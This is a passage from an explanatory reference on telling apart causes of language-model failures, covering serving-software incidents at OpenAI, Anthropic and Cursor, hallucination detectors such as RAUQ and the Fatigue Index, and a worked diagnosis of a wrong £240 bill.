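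The mix of errors in the database may also be unrepresentative. LawDistrict classified 53% of 3,609 errors as invented cases, 26% as misdescriptions of real cases and 20% as false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). A search is enough to reveal an invented case, but someone has to read the opinion to find a misdescription, so courts probably miss more misdescriptions.

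The database also cannot be used to rank models. Of its 587 American entries that involved lawyers, only 117 named the AI tool, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. About 57 of those named ChatGPT or a GPT model, but that could reflect how many lawyers use these tools.

Even the trend is uncertain, because Charlotin keeps adding older decisions and the counts for recent quarters are probably incomplete. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. Some of the latest additions do appear to be older cases. The total rose by 150 between 10 October, when Vaquill recorded 2,184 cases, and Robert's article. At most 117 of those cases can be from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 are from earlier quarters if the quarters follow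 the dates of the decisions.

Charlotin told NPR in 2025 that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases than he had found. In the 2026 interview, he said there were not that many, all things considered. Both remarks can be true, because the total could be several times the number he had found and still be small compared with the number of court filings. The total can't be determined from the database.

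### ChatGPT's nonsense in February 2024

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began giving some users nonsensical answers. One contained the phrase "keep the line as if AI in the room", as ITPro reported in *ChatGPT has gone haywire, and nobody knows why*. The problem seemed to affect only GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model. The text resembled the machine-written novel's ungrammatical chapters, which He and colleagues attributed to attention collapse.

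The cause was a software change made the same day. A language model represents tokens as numbers, and OpenAI explains in *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) that the model chose slightly wrong numbers and so produced nonsensical word sequences. This happened because the inference kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), gave incorrect results in certain GPU configurations.

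OpenAI's status page listed the issue as identified seven minutes after announcing an investigation into reports of unexpected responses. The short explanation does not describe how engineers traced the fault, which calculation failed, or why testing before release had not caught it. The tests may have run on configurations where the kernels worked correctly.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

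Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

| Fault | Symptoms | Cause | Known extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Worse answers, often for the rest of a conversation | Some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a context window of one million tokens | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
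| Corrupted output | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious syntax errors in code | A faulty optimisation gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare | Opus 4 and 4.1 for four days, Sonnet 4 for nine |
| Faulty token selection | No specific example published | A compiler bug could remove the most probable token from the choices | Confirmed in Haiku 3.5, suspected in Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

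Claude uses nucleus sampling, so the software has to find the most probable tokens before it draws one. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its software for TPUs, Google's AI chips, sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens as the most probable. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper bug in the operation that quickly finds an approximate list of the top tokens. That operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes.

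This kind of fault can make a sound model give a wrong answer. Suppose the model has calculated the bill for the customer who returned three boxes, and its probabilities for the next token are 90% for "180", 6% for "240" and 4% for "200". If the software drops "180" and rescales the other two probabilities to add up to 1, the probability of "240" rises to 60%. The attention weights and hidden states for that step would look normal, because the error happens after the last layer.

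Users started reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell these reports from the usual complaints. It began investigating late in the month, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Engineers reproduced the token-selection bug with a small program that failed on TPUs but ran correctly on ordinary processors, which is strong evidence that the compiler was responsible. The evidence for Sonnet 4 is much weaker, because they could not reproduce the bug there.

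Ordinary evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and partly because scores varied too much from run to run. If a model answers 90% of 1,000 test questions correctly, chance alone gives that score a standard error of about 0.9 points. Misrouting that affected 0.8% of the questions and made all of those answers wrong would lower the score by only about 0.7 points, less than one standard error. Someone whose whole conversation went to the wrong server could still have found Claude much worse than usual.

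Privacy rules made the search harder by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent more requests to the wrong servers, but nobody immediately connected it with the surge of complaints that day. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users.

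### A coding agent that lost its reasoning

In 2026, a bug made Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, appear forgetful and repetitive. The agent normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it edited a file or used a tool. On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block of reasoning.

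An agent may decide not to change a file because another program depends on it. If the software then deletes that reason, the agent may edit the file on a later turn or work through the same question again. Models in the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues coped without their earlier reasoning, but they could recalculate each sum. A coding agent often can't recover the reason for a decision from the code alone.

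The result fits the definition of reasoning drift because the agent moved away from its own earlier steps. Its repetition also resembled looping. Researchers have suggested that loops can come from an unlearned step in a proof or from attention fixed on recent text, but neither is needed to explain this case.

The bug passed code reviews and automated tests, and appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One of them, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April. The bug also made the system reprocess text instead of reusing stored results, which Anthropic believes is why users reported reaching their usage limits unusually fast. Weak attention inside the model would not readily explain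 why users reached their limits faster.

Two other changes made the agent worse over the same period. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, and on 16 April it told the model to keep its final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. Weeks of testing had revealed no problem with the length limit. When engineers later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This result is better evidence than the timing of complaints because the engineers changed the instruction and measured the effect.

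According to the blog ai-suka (2026), a user had meanwhile analysed 6,852 session files and attributed the decline to a single variable, how deeply the model reasoned. Anthropic's account also includes a reduction in reasoning, but the user's explanation omits the deleted history and the length limit. The user also blamed updates from February, before the earliest of Anthropic's three changes. Either the user misdated the start of the problem or the three changes do not explain all of it. Fortune (2026) quotes another user who welcomed Anthropic's explanation but doubted that it had settled every issue.

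### Summaries and a sudden switch to Korean

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, drew similar complaints after the release of GPT-5-Codex in September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found no single large cause, but did find out why the agent had switched languages in the middle of an answer. In the published example, an explanation of some code began in English and ended in Korean.

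A bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the tokens a model may choose so that its output follows a required format, produced token sequences unlike those the model had learned from. The team linked the reports of language switching to this bug, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The symptom resembled Anthropic's corrupted output, but the software error was different.

The team changed its feedback command so that engineers could find such faults by tracing a reported conversation to the hardware that had processed it. They also tested each type of hardware and removed some older machines that performed slightly worse. Before that, the company had seen no obvious problem in its own use of Codex or in its main product statistics.

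Compaction was a more common problem. When a session nearly fills the context window, Codex asks the model for a summary, clears the conversation and continues from the summary. Tibo reports that performance fell as sessions were compacted more times. The report does not describe the tests, so it is unclear whether they separated the effect of compaction from that of a longer or harder task. The team changed the software to avoid summarizing earlier summaries, which could lose more detail each time.

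Cursor, a code editor that can use models from several companies, had a comparable problem in March 2026. In the forum thread *Agents doing weird things since Mon-Tues 9-10th?* (2026), a user reported that agents skipped tasks, forgot their work and invented new goals. The user listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The reply attributed the behavior to known problems with summaries that lose context in long chats. If all the listed models failed in this way, shared software is a more likely cause than a sudden fault in each. In simulated businesses such as Vending-Bench, it can also be unclear whether an agent forgot something or the software had removed it.

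### Ruling out the software

These incidents show why an investigator should rule out the serving software as the cause before blaming the model. The most useful evidence is the exact input the model received, including any summaries, deletions and hidden instructions. The Codex team compared these inputs across several months and found two extra newline characters, which did not affect performance.

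The investigator can then run the same input on different hardware or through a different service. Anthropic's output-corruption and token-selection bugs did not affect Claude on other companies' platforms, and the 2026 changes to Claude Code did not affect the API, through which developers use the model directly. Outsiders could therefore have noticed a difference by comparing services. One comparison might not be enough, because the token-selection bug could appear on one request and disappear on the next.

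Whether an answer counts as a hallucination can depend on the exact input the model received. Suppose a user tells an assistant about an order for 12 boxes at £20 each, three of which were returned, and the software later replaces the conversation with a summary that omits the returns. The model then receives only the original order and answers £240. This contradicts the full conversation, but the summary supports it. If a model wrote the summary, the error may have begun there.

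Ruling out a fault in the surrounding software does not identify what went wrong inside the model. None of the OpenAI or Anthropic accounts discussed here includes attention weights or hidden states from a failed response. If an assistant stops following an instruction after two hours, engineers can check a complete log to see whether the instruction was still in the prompt. If it was, they still cannot tell from the log whether prompt-attention decay or another fault was responsible.

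## Studies that tell the failures apart

Researchers can't use a deployed system's log to tell apart two faults that produce the same text, and many benchmarks have a similar limitation. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of hallucination benchmarks and detectors, notes that tests such as HaluEval reduce different failures to a single label, hallucinated or not. A detector that scores well on such a test may be responding to any of the failures that label covers. To find out whether a sign is specific to one failure, researchers have to test it on at least two.

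### RAUQ and the two types of hallucination

In *The Map of Misbelief* (November 2025), Hajji and colleagues tested the same detectors on extrinsic and intrinsic hallucination in six open models. The extrinsic tests were PreciseWikiQA and NonExistentRefusal. The intrinsic tests were the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 and the FaithEval passages that contradict common knowledge or themselves.

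Their own detectors are variants of RAUQ (recurrent attention-based uncertainty quantification), a method from Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B was asked what King Henry is holding in the *Portrait of Henry VIII* and answered a falcon, but the correct answer is gloves and a dagger. One attention head in layer 29 attended strongly to the preceding token for most of the answer, but this attention dropped sharply at "falcon".

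RAUQ looks for such drops. In each layer, it selects the head that attends most to the preceding token, averaged over the answer. It then computes a confidence *c* for each token:

$$c_1 = p_1, \qquad c_t = \alpha\, p_t + (1-\alpha)\, a_t\, c_{t-1}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to token *t*, $a_t$ is the selected head's attention from that token to the one before it, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6. The attention weight is 0.7 from the second token to the first and 0.1 from the third to the second, and α is 0.5.

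1. The first confidence is the token's probability, 0.8.
2. The second is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.73.
3. The third is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.73, or about 0.34.

The answer's uncertainty is the average of −ln *c* over the three tokens, about 0.54. If the last attention weight had stayed at 0.7, the third token's confidence would have been about 0.56 and the answer's uncertainty 0.38. RAUQ repeats the calculation for each layer in the middle third of the model and keeps the highest result.

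The method needs only one answer, so it adds less than 1% to the running time, whereas semantic entropy made the same process take more than five times as long. Like semantic entropy, however, it can assign low uncertainty to wrong answers. Most of the wrong answers with low uncertainty that Vazhentsev and colleagues examined were common misbeliefs.

### How much of the result comes from attention

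Hajji and colleagues replaced attention to the preceding token with the average attention to all input tokens. They reasoned that a token that draws little on the supplied text is more likely to come from the model's training. The table shows the AUROC of several detectors for Qwen2.5-7B on the passages that contradict themselves.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.469 |
| Perplexity | 0.504 |
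| Original RAUQ | 0.709 |
| RAUQ with attention to the input | 0.722 |
| RAUQ with attention to all earlier tokens | 0.722 |

Semantic entropy did best on the extrinsic tests. The researchers suggest that a model without the relevant fact gives varied answers, while a contradictory passage leads it to give similar answers each time. Semantic entropy can detect only the first kind of error. They conclude that attention to the input is better suited to detecting intrinsic hallucination.

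The results don't fully support that conclusion. The original RAUQ, which uses only attention between answer tokens, scored 0.709, so attention to the input added only 0.013. The researchers also chose α to maximise AUROC on the same benchmarks they used to compare the detectors, an advantage that semantic entropy and perplexity did not have.

The formula itself gives another reason for doubt. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so its average attention to *m* input tokens can't exceed 1/*m*, or 0.002 for an input of 500 tokens. Unless a token is very improbable, its confidence is then almost exactly $\alpha p_t$. If the first token keeps its original rule, the uncertainty of an answer with *T* tokens is approximately

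$$u \approx -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t + \left(1-\frac{1}{T}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The first part is the logarithm of perplexity, which was no better than guessing on this test. The second part depends only on the length of the answer. With α at 0.2, it is 0 for one token, 0.80 for two and 1.53 for twenty. If wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones, the detector could therefore reach a high AUROC without useful information from attention. Setting the attention weights to zero and recomputing the scores would show how much the weights contribute.

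Attention sinks complicate the measure further because the average over the input includes the first token. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) avoids this by zeroing attention to the start marker, since some models give that marker a disproportionate share.

It is also unclear whether a special head carries the signal. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that averaging over all heads largely hid the difference between correct and incorrect answers. But when Hajji and colleagues combined all their data sets, the head-averaging version did slightly better than the original in five of the six models.

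Combining data sets can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose two sets of equal size have error rates of 90% and 10%, and a detector scores every answer in the first set 1 and every answer in the second 0. Its AUROC is 0.5 within each set but 0.90 for the two together. Something similar may have happened here, at least for Mistral-7B, whose uncertainty was clearly higher for invented names than for answerable SQuAD questions but gave a much less distinct signal within SQuAD.

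### The same detectors on longer answers

Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 uncertainty scores, including semantic entropy, RAUQ and AttentionScore, which uses each token's attention to itself. The table shows the scores' average AUROC for three models. RAGTruth tests intrinsic hallucination, and the other tasks test extrinsic hallucination.

| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
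|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| RAUQ | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| AttentionScore | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Response length | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Semantic entropy again did better on short factual questions than on intrinsic hallucination, but so did RAUQ. RAUQ's settings may explain part of the difference from *The Map of Misbelief*. Agnimo and colleagues used a fixed α of 0.5 with token probabilities, while Vazhentsev and colleagues recommend an α of 0.9 and an entropy-based confidence measure for chat models like these.

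Response length is another possible explanation. The reference answers in PreciseWikiQA average about 6 tokens, while RAGTruth responses average 194. Semantic entropy scored only 0.54 on LongWiki, where responses are long but hallucinations are extrinsic. It also failed on the contradictory passages, which have the opposite combination, intrinsic hallucination in a question-answering task. Semantic entropy was therefore useful mainly for short answers that depend on the model's own knowledge. Type and length both seem to matter, although these comparisons also involve different models and questions.

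The contrast was even larger for Mistral-7B, where one measure of disagreement between sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.81 on PreciseWikiQA and 0.29 on RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, the sampled responses usually disagreed less when the original response contained a hallucination, so a developer who treated disagreement as a general sign of hallucination would often flag the wrong responses.

AttentionScore's results are within 0.02 of those for response length on every task, so length may be why it looks better suited to intrinsic hallucination. The score adds up a positive number for every token in the prompt and response, so longer texts tend to score higher. Length may not explain everything, because AttentionScore's AUROC was 0.77 among the longest Llama 2 13B responses, though it was 0.50 among the shortest.

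RAGTruth also distinguishes claims that conflict with the document from claims that the document merely doesn't support. The ranking of the scores was very similar for both kinds of claim, which suggests that a detector's performance depends more on the task than on this distinction.

How well hidden states reveal hallucinations also depends on the task. *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs* (2026) detects hallucinations from changes in hidden states between layers. The method's AUROC was typically above 0.65 for question answering, but the signal was weaker for summaries and dialogue, where errors are often small changes to otherwise correct text.

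Some of these studies do not use the HalluLens definitions. For example, *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) classifies invented content with no basis in external knowledge as extrinsic, even when a source document is available.

### The Fatigue Index

In *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) combine attention with two other signals to detect text that deteriorates as a model writes. They use "fatigue" as an analogy and do not claim that a model experiences anything.

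Their Fatigue Index uses three measurements at each step:

- Prompt attention is the share of last-layer attention that goes to the first 64 tokens of the prompt, averaged over heads. A lower share raises the index.
- Embedding drift is the distance between the current hidden state and that of the last prompt token. A greater distance raises the index, up to a fixed limit.
- Output entropy raises the index when it falls outside a "healthy band" of 3.8 to 5.0.

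The index is a weighted sum of three penalties between 0 and 1:

$$\text{FI} = 0.40\,\phi_A + 0.25\,\phi_D + 0.35\,\phi_E$$

Suppose 5% of the attention goes to the prompt, the distance is 60% of its limit, and output entropy is 1.9, half the lower end of the band. The penalties are 0.95, 0.6 and 0.5, so the index is 0.38 + 0.15 + 0.175, or about 0.71.

The main experiments used 27,405 texts that OPT-2.7B, a small open model, had written in response to questions from three data sets. On HotpotQA, one of these sets, Marwah and colleagues used the index to identify the quarter of texts with the most repetition. The results table gives these AUROCs:

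| Signal | AUROC for severe repetition |
|---|---|
| Fatigue Index | 0.976 |
| Output entropy alone | 0.954 |
| Embedding drift alone | 0.929 |
| Low prompt attention alone | 0.307 |

The figures vary within the paper. The index has an AUROC of 0.95 in the abstract and 0.978 in the text, where drift scores 0.951. The abstract gives a correlation of 0.94 between the index and repetition, but the results for the three data sets range from 0.82 to 0.86.

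The attention result contradicts the idea behind the index. An AUROC of 0.307 means that in about 69% of pairs, prompt attention was higher for the highly repetitive text than for the other text. Marwah and colleagues still give attention the largest weight, which they justify by its relevance to instructions. The index may work anyway because the penalty is close to 1 whenever prompt attention is low. If prompt attention is low for most texts, the attention term adds nearly 0.40 to each of their scores and barely changes the ranking.

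An attention sink could explain why the signal points the wrong way. Duan and colleagues found that looping models attend mostly to the sink at the start and to recent tokens. The first 64 tokens of the prompt usually include that sink, so looping could raise attention to those tokens even if the model attends less to the instructions. He and colleagues instead measured attention only to the parts of the prompt that stated the requirements, and it fell to nearly zero in their repetitive diary.

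The entropy band is doubtful too. In a comparison of nine other models, average output entropy ranged from 0.31 to 3.59, so every model's average was below the band. The lowest value came from Llama-2-13B-Chat, which produced grammatical refusals. Standard refusals are predictable text, so low entropy alone can't distinguish them from loops.

An alarm set at the proposed threshold of 0.50 would probably go off too often, since the index averaged between 0.81 and 0.83 in all three data sets. The index is also limited as an early warning, because its correlation with eventual repetition was only 0.38 to 0.43 over the first 20 tokens. Once repetition has begun, a program can count repeated phrases without access to the model's internals.

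The results provide little evidence about the other failures. Marwah and colleagues explicitly exclude hallucination, factual errors and departures from instructions that do not appear as repetition. They also limited each output to 120 tokens, which is short for a study of long generation. Embedding drift does not measure reasoning drift either. A hidden state has to change as a model moves from "12 − 3" to "9" and then to "£180", and hidden states drifted in most of the models they tested, including ones that remained coherent.

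### Errors that fit two categories

Some errors fit more than one category, even with better measurements. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes false statements that a model makes during its reasoning although it has the relevant knowledge. Such a statement is an extrinsic hallucination. If the reasoning trace was correct up to that point and then continues from the false statement, the error is also reasoning drift. Asking for the fact on its own can show that the model has the knowledge, but not which part of the trace led to the error.

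*GUARD* (2026) studies unlearning, which trains a model to suppress particular facts. It sorts representative responses from one distilled reasoning model into fabrication, broken structure and language collapse, and a response can belong to more than one group. Suppressing a fact by making the protected answer less likely led to invented substitutes, while redirecting the model's internal representations led to repetition, empty traces or broken formatting. Because the model and the task stayed the same, this suggests that different internal disturbances can produce different visible failures. However, a hand classification of representative examples can't show how often that happens, and damage from unlearning may not resemble ordinary failures.

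Studies of chatbots with long-term memory find the source of an error by elimination. *MemGuard* (2026) looks for errors in how the model wrote the answer only after ruling out stored memories and retrieved text. An evaluator then classifies the error, for example as substituting knowledge from training or inventing a chain of reasoning. *MemFail* (2026) likewise counts an error as a reasoning failure only if the system had stored and retrieved the necessary information.

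Elimination works only if the answer is wrong. In an example from *MemFail*, Marek gives a carved coin only to friends of at least seven years. A user who has known him for eight years asks whether he will give them the coin, and the model answers that he probably will, but that it isn't guaranteed. *MemFail* classifies this as a reasoning failure, but the model's caution seems correct. Seven years of friendship is required for the coin but doesn't guarantee it, and according to the retrieved memory, Marek is only "usually" ready to give it.

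### Signs and their other causes

The table lists one sign for each failure, the best evidence discussed in this reference, and something else that can produce the same sign.

| Failure | Sign | Access needed | Best evidence | Another cause of the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic hallucination | Sampled answers differ in meaning | Output text | Semantic entropy did best on extrinsic tests in the comparison by Hajji and colleagues | An ambiguous question with several correct answers |
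| Intrinsic hallucination | A claim lacks support in the supplied text | Output and exact input | Human annotators marked unsupported words in RAGTruth | Software removed the supporting text before the model received it |
| Attention-entropy collapse | Attention entropy near zero during unstable training | Attention weights during training | Zhai and colleagues forced entropy down and training became unstable | An excessive learning rate could cause both |
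| Rank collapse | Vectors of different tokens become nearly identical | Hidden states | Dong and colleagues removed skip connections and the vectors converged | The text repeats similar tokens |
| Attention dispersion | Relevant text contributes less as the input grows | Attention weights and value vectors | Gollapudi and colleagues restricted the competing documents and accuracy recovered | A later token already holds the information |
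| Prompt-attention decay | Instructions receive a falling share of attention | Attention weights | Extra attention to the system prompt made Llama 2 70B follow it more closely | Any growing text spreads attention over more tokens |
| Reasoning drift | A correct intermediate answer, then a wrong one | Reasoning trace and correct answer | Lee and colleagues counted abandoned answers in written traces | The correct answer was a lucky guess |
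| Looping | The same text recurs without progress | Output text | Pipis and colleagues measured loops directly, and a teacher model escaped one | The software deletes the agent's earlier reasoning |

A reader can see looping, or a claim that contradicts the supplied text, directly in the output, and only the cause remains uncertain. Disagreement between samples is weaker evidence because it shows only that an extrinsic hallucination is more likely. Signs in attention weights and hidden states are even harder to use. Li and colleagues point out in *OpenHalDet* that methods that need internal signals suit open models better than closed models reached through an API.

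### Checking the £240 bill

None of these signs is enough to diagnose a single wrong answer. An investigator can learn more by changing one thing at a time. The following sequence combines methods from separate experiments and has not been validated as a test. It starts with the changes that need the least access to the model.

Suppose a model bills a customer £240 for 12 boxes at £20 each, although the record shows that the customer returned 3. The investigator saves the exact input, runs it 50 times with the same settings, and gets £240 in 40 runs and the correct £180 in the other 10. The investigator needs to compare later results with this 80% error rate, because a single correct answer could easily occur by chance.

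The investigator checks the serving software first. If the saved input lacks the line about the return, the model never received the evidence. Otherwise, the investigator can run the same model on different hardware or through another service. If errors fall from 40 to 2, that would suggest a problem with the software or its settings. If the error rate stays the same, a fault in the original service is less likely, but both services could share the same bug.

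The next check is to shorten the input to the customer's record alone. If the errors largely disappear, the surrounding text contributed to them. This doesn't establish attention dispersion, because other orders in the file could have confused the model or the long input could have shortened its reasoning. Two further versions help to separate these explanations:

- Neutral text replaces the other orders, with the total length unchanged. If this removes the errors, competition from similar orders is a better explanation than length.
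- The line about the return moves next to the question, with the rest of the file unchanged. If this removes the errors, the position of the evidence matters.

If the model still answers £240 from the short record, the error does not require a long input. The model may have misread the line or miscalculated.

Removing the line about the return reveals little about the original error, because £240 then becomes the correct answer. A better test is to change the number of returned boxes to 5, which makes the correct total £140. If the model still answers £240, the number has little influence on its answer. If it answers £140, it can use the line, and something specific to the original version may have caused the error. Neither result shows whether the attention step or a later layer was responsible.

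The investigator can also delete the whole record, so that the only supported response is that the total is unknown. If the model still answers £240, it may have taken the figure from an earlier message or guessed it. For a question about public facts, the investigator can run an equivalent check by asking for the deciding fact without any documents, as Hu and colleagues did with their pairs of scientists. A correct answer would suggest that the model had the knowledge but failed to use it. A private order should not be in the training data, so this check can't separate missing from unused knowledge in that case.

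Of the 50 original runs, 40 answered £240 and 10 answered £180, which gives a semantic entropy of about 0.72 bits. An error this consistent suggests that something pushes the model towards one figure. The consistency doesn't identify the type of hallucination, since models can repeat a popular misconception as consistently as they misread a passage. A majority vote would not help, because 80% of the answers are wrong.

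If the model writes out its reasoning, an investigator can look for the first wrong step. Suppose the model writes 12 − 3 = 9 and then multiplies £20 by 12. This fits the narrow definition of reasoning drift. To test the remaining steps, the investigator could replace the multiplication with 9 × £20 and sample 50 continuations. If nearly all end at £180, the later reasoning was sound and the error entered at or before the replaced line. The model may still have settled on £240 internally before writing it, and Thoria and colleagues' estimates of commitment points can't show whether it did.

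The final check, which requires an open model, is to change the model's internals. The investigator can strengthen attention to the line about the return, or take the hidden state of the "9" from a successful run and insert it at the same place in a failed run. As a control, the investigator makes the same change with an irrelevant line or token. If only the relevant change produces £180, the answer depends on information at that point, though the original fault may be elsewhere. Without this check, the investigator can't confirm any form of attention collapse in a closed model.

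The results may support more than one label. Suppose that replacing the other orders with neutral text of the same length removes the error, the failed traces never mention the return, and increasing attention to the return line restores £180. The best explanation would be that the other orders compete with the return for attention. The wrong answer would also be an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the record. Reasoning drift in the narrow sense would be unlikely, because the traces contain no correct step for the model to abandon.

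Researchers could validate the sequence by planting known faults in a working system. They might make the sampler drop the most probable token, stop the model from attending to the return line, or change a number in the trace. Investigators who did not know which fault was planted would then apply the checks and name a cause. The share of correct diagnoses would measure how well the sequence works on planted faults, though natural failures may have several causes at once.
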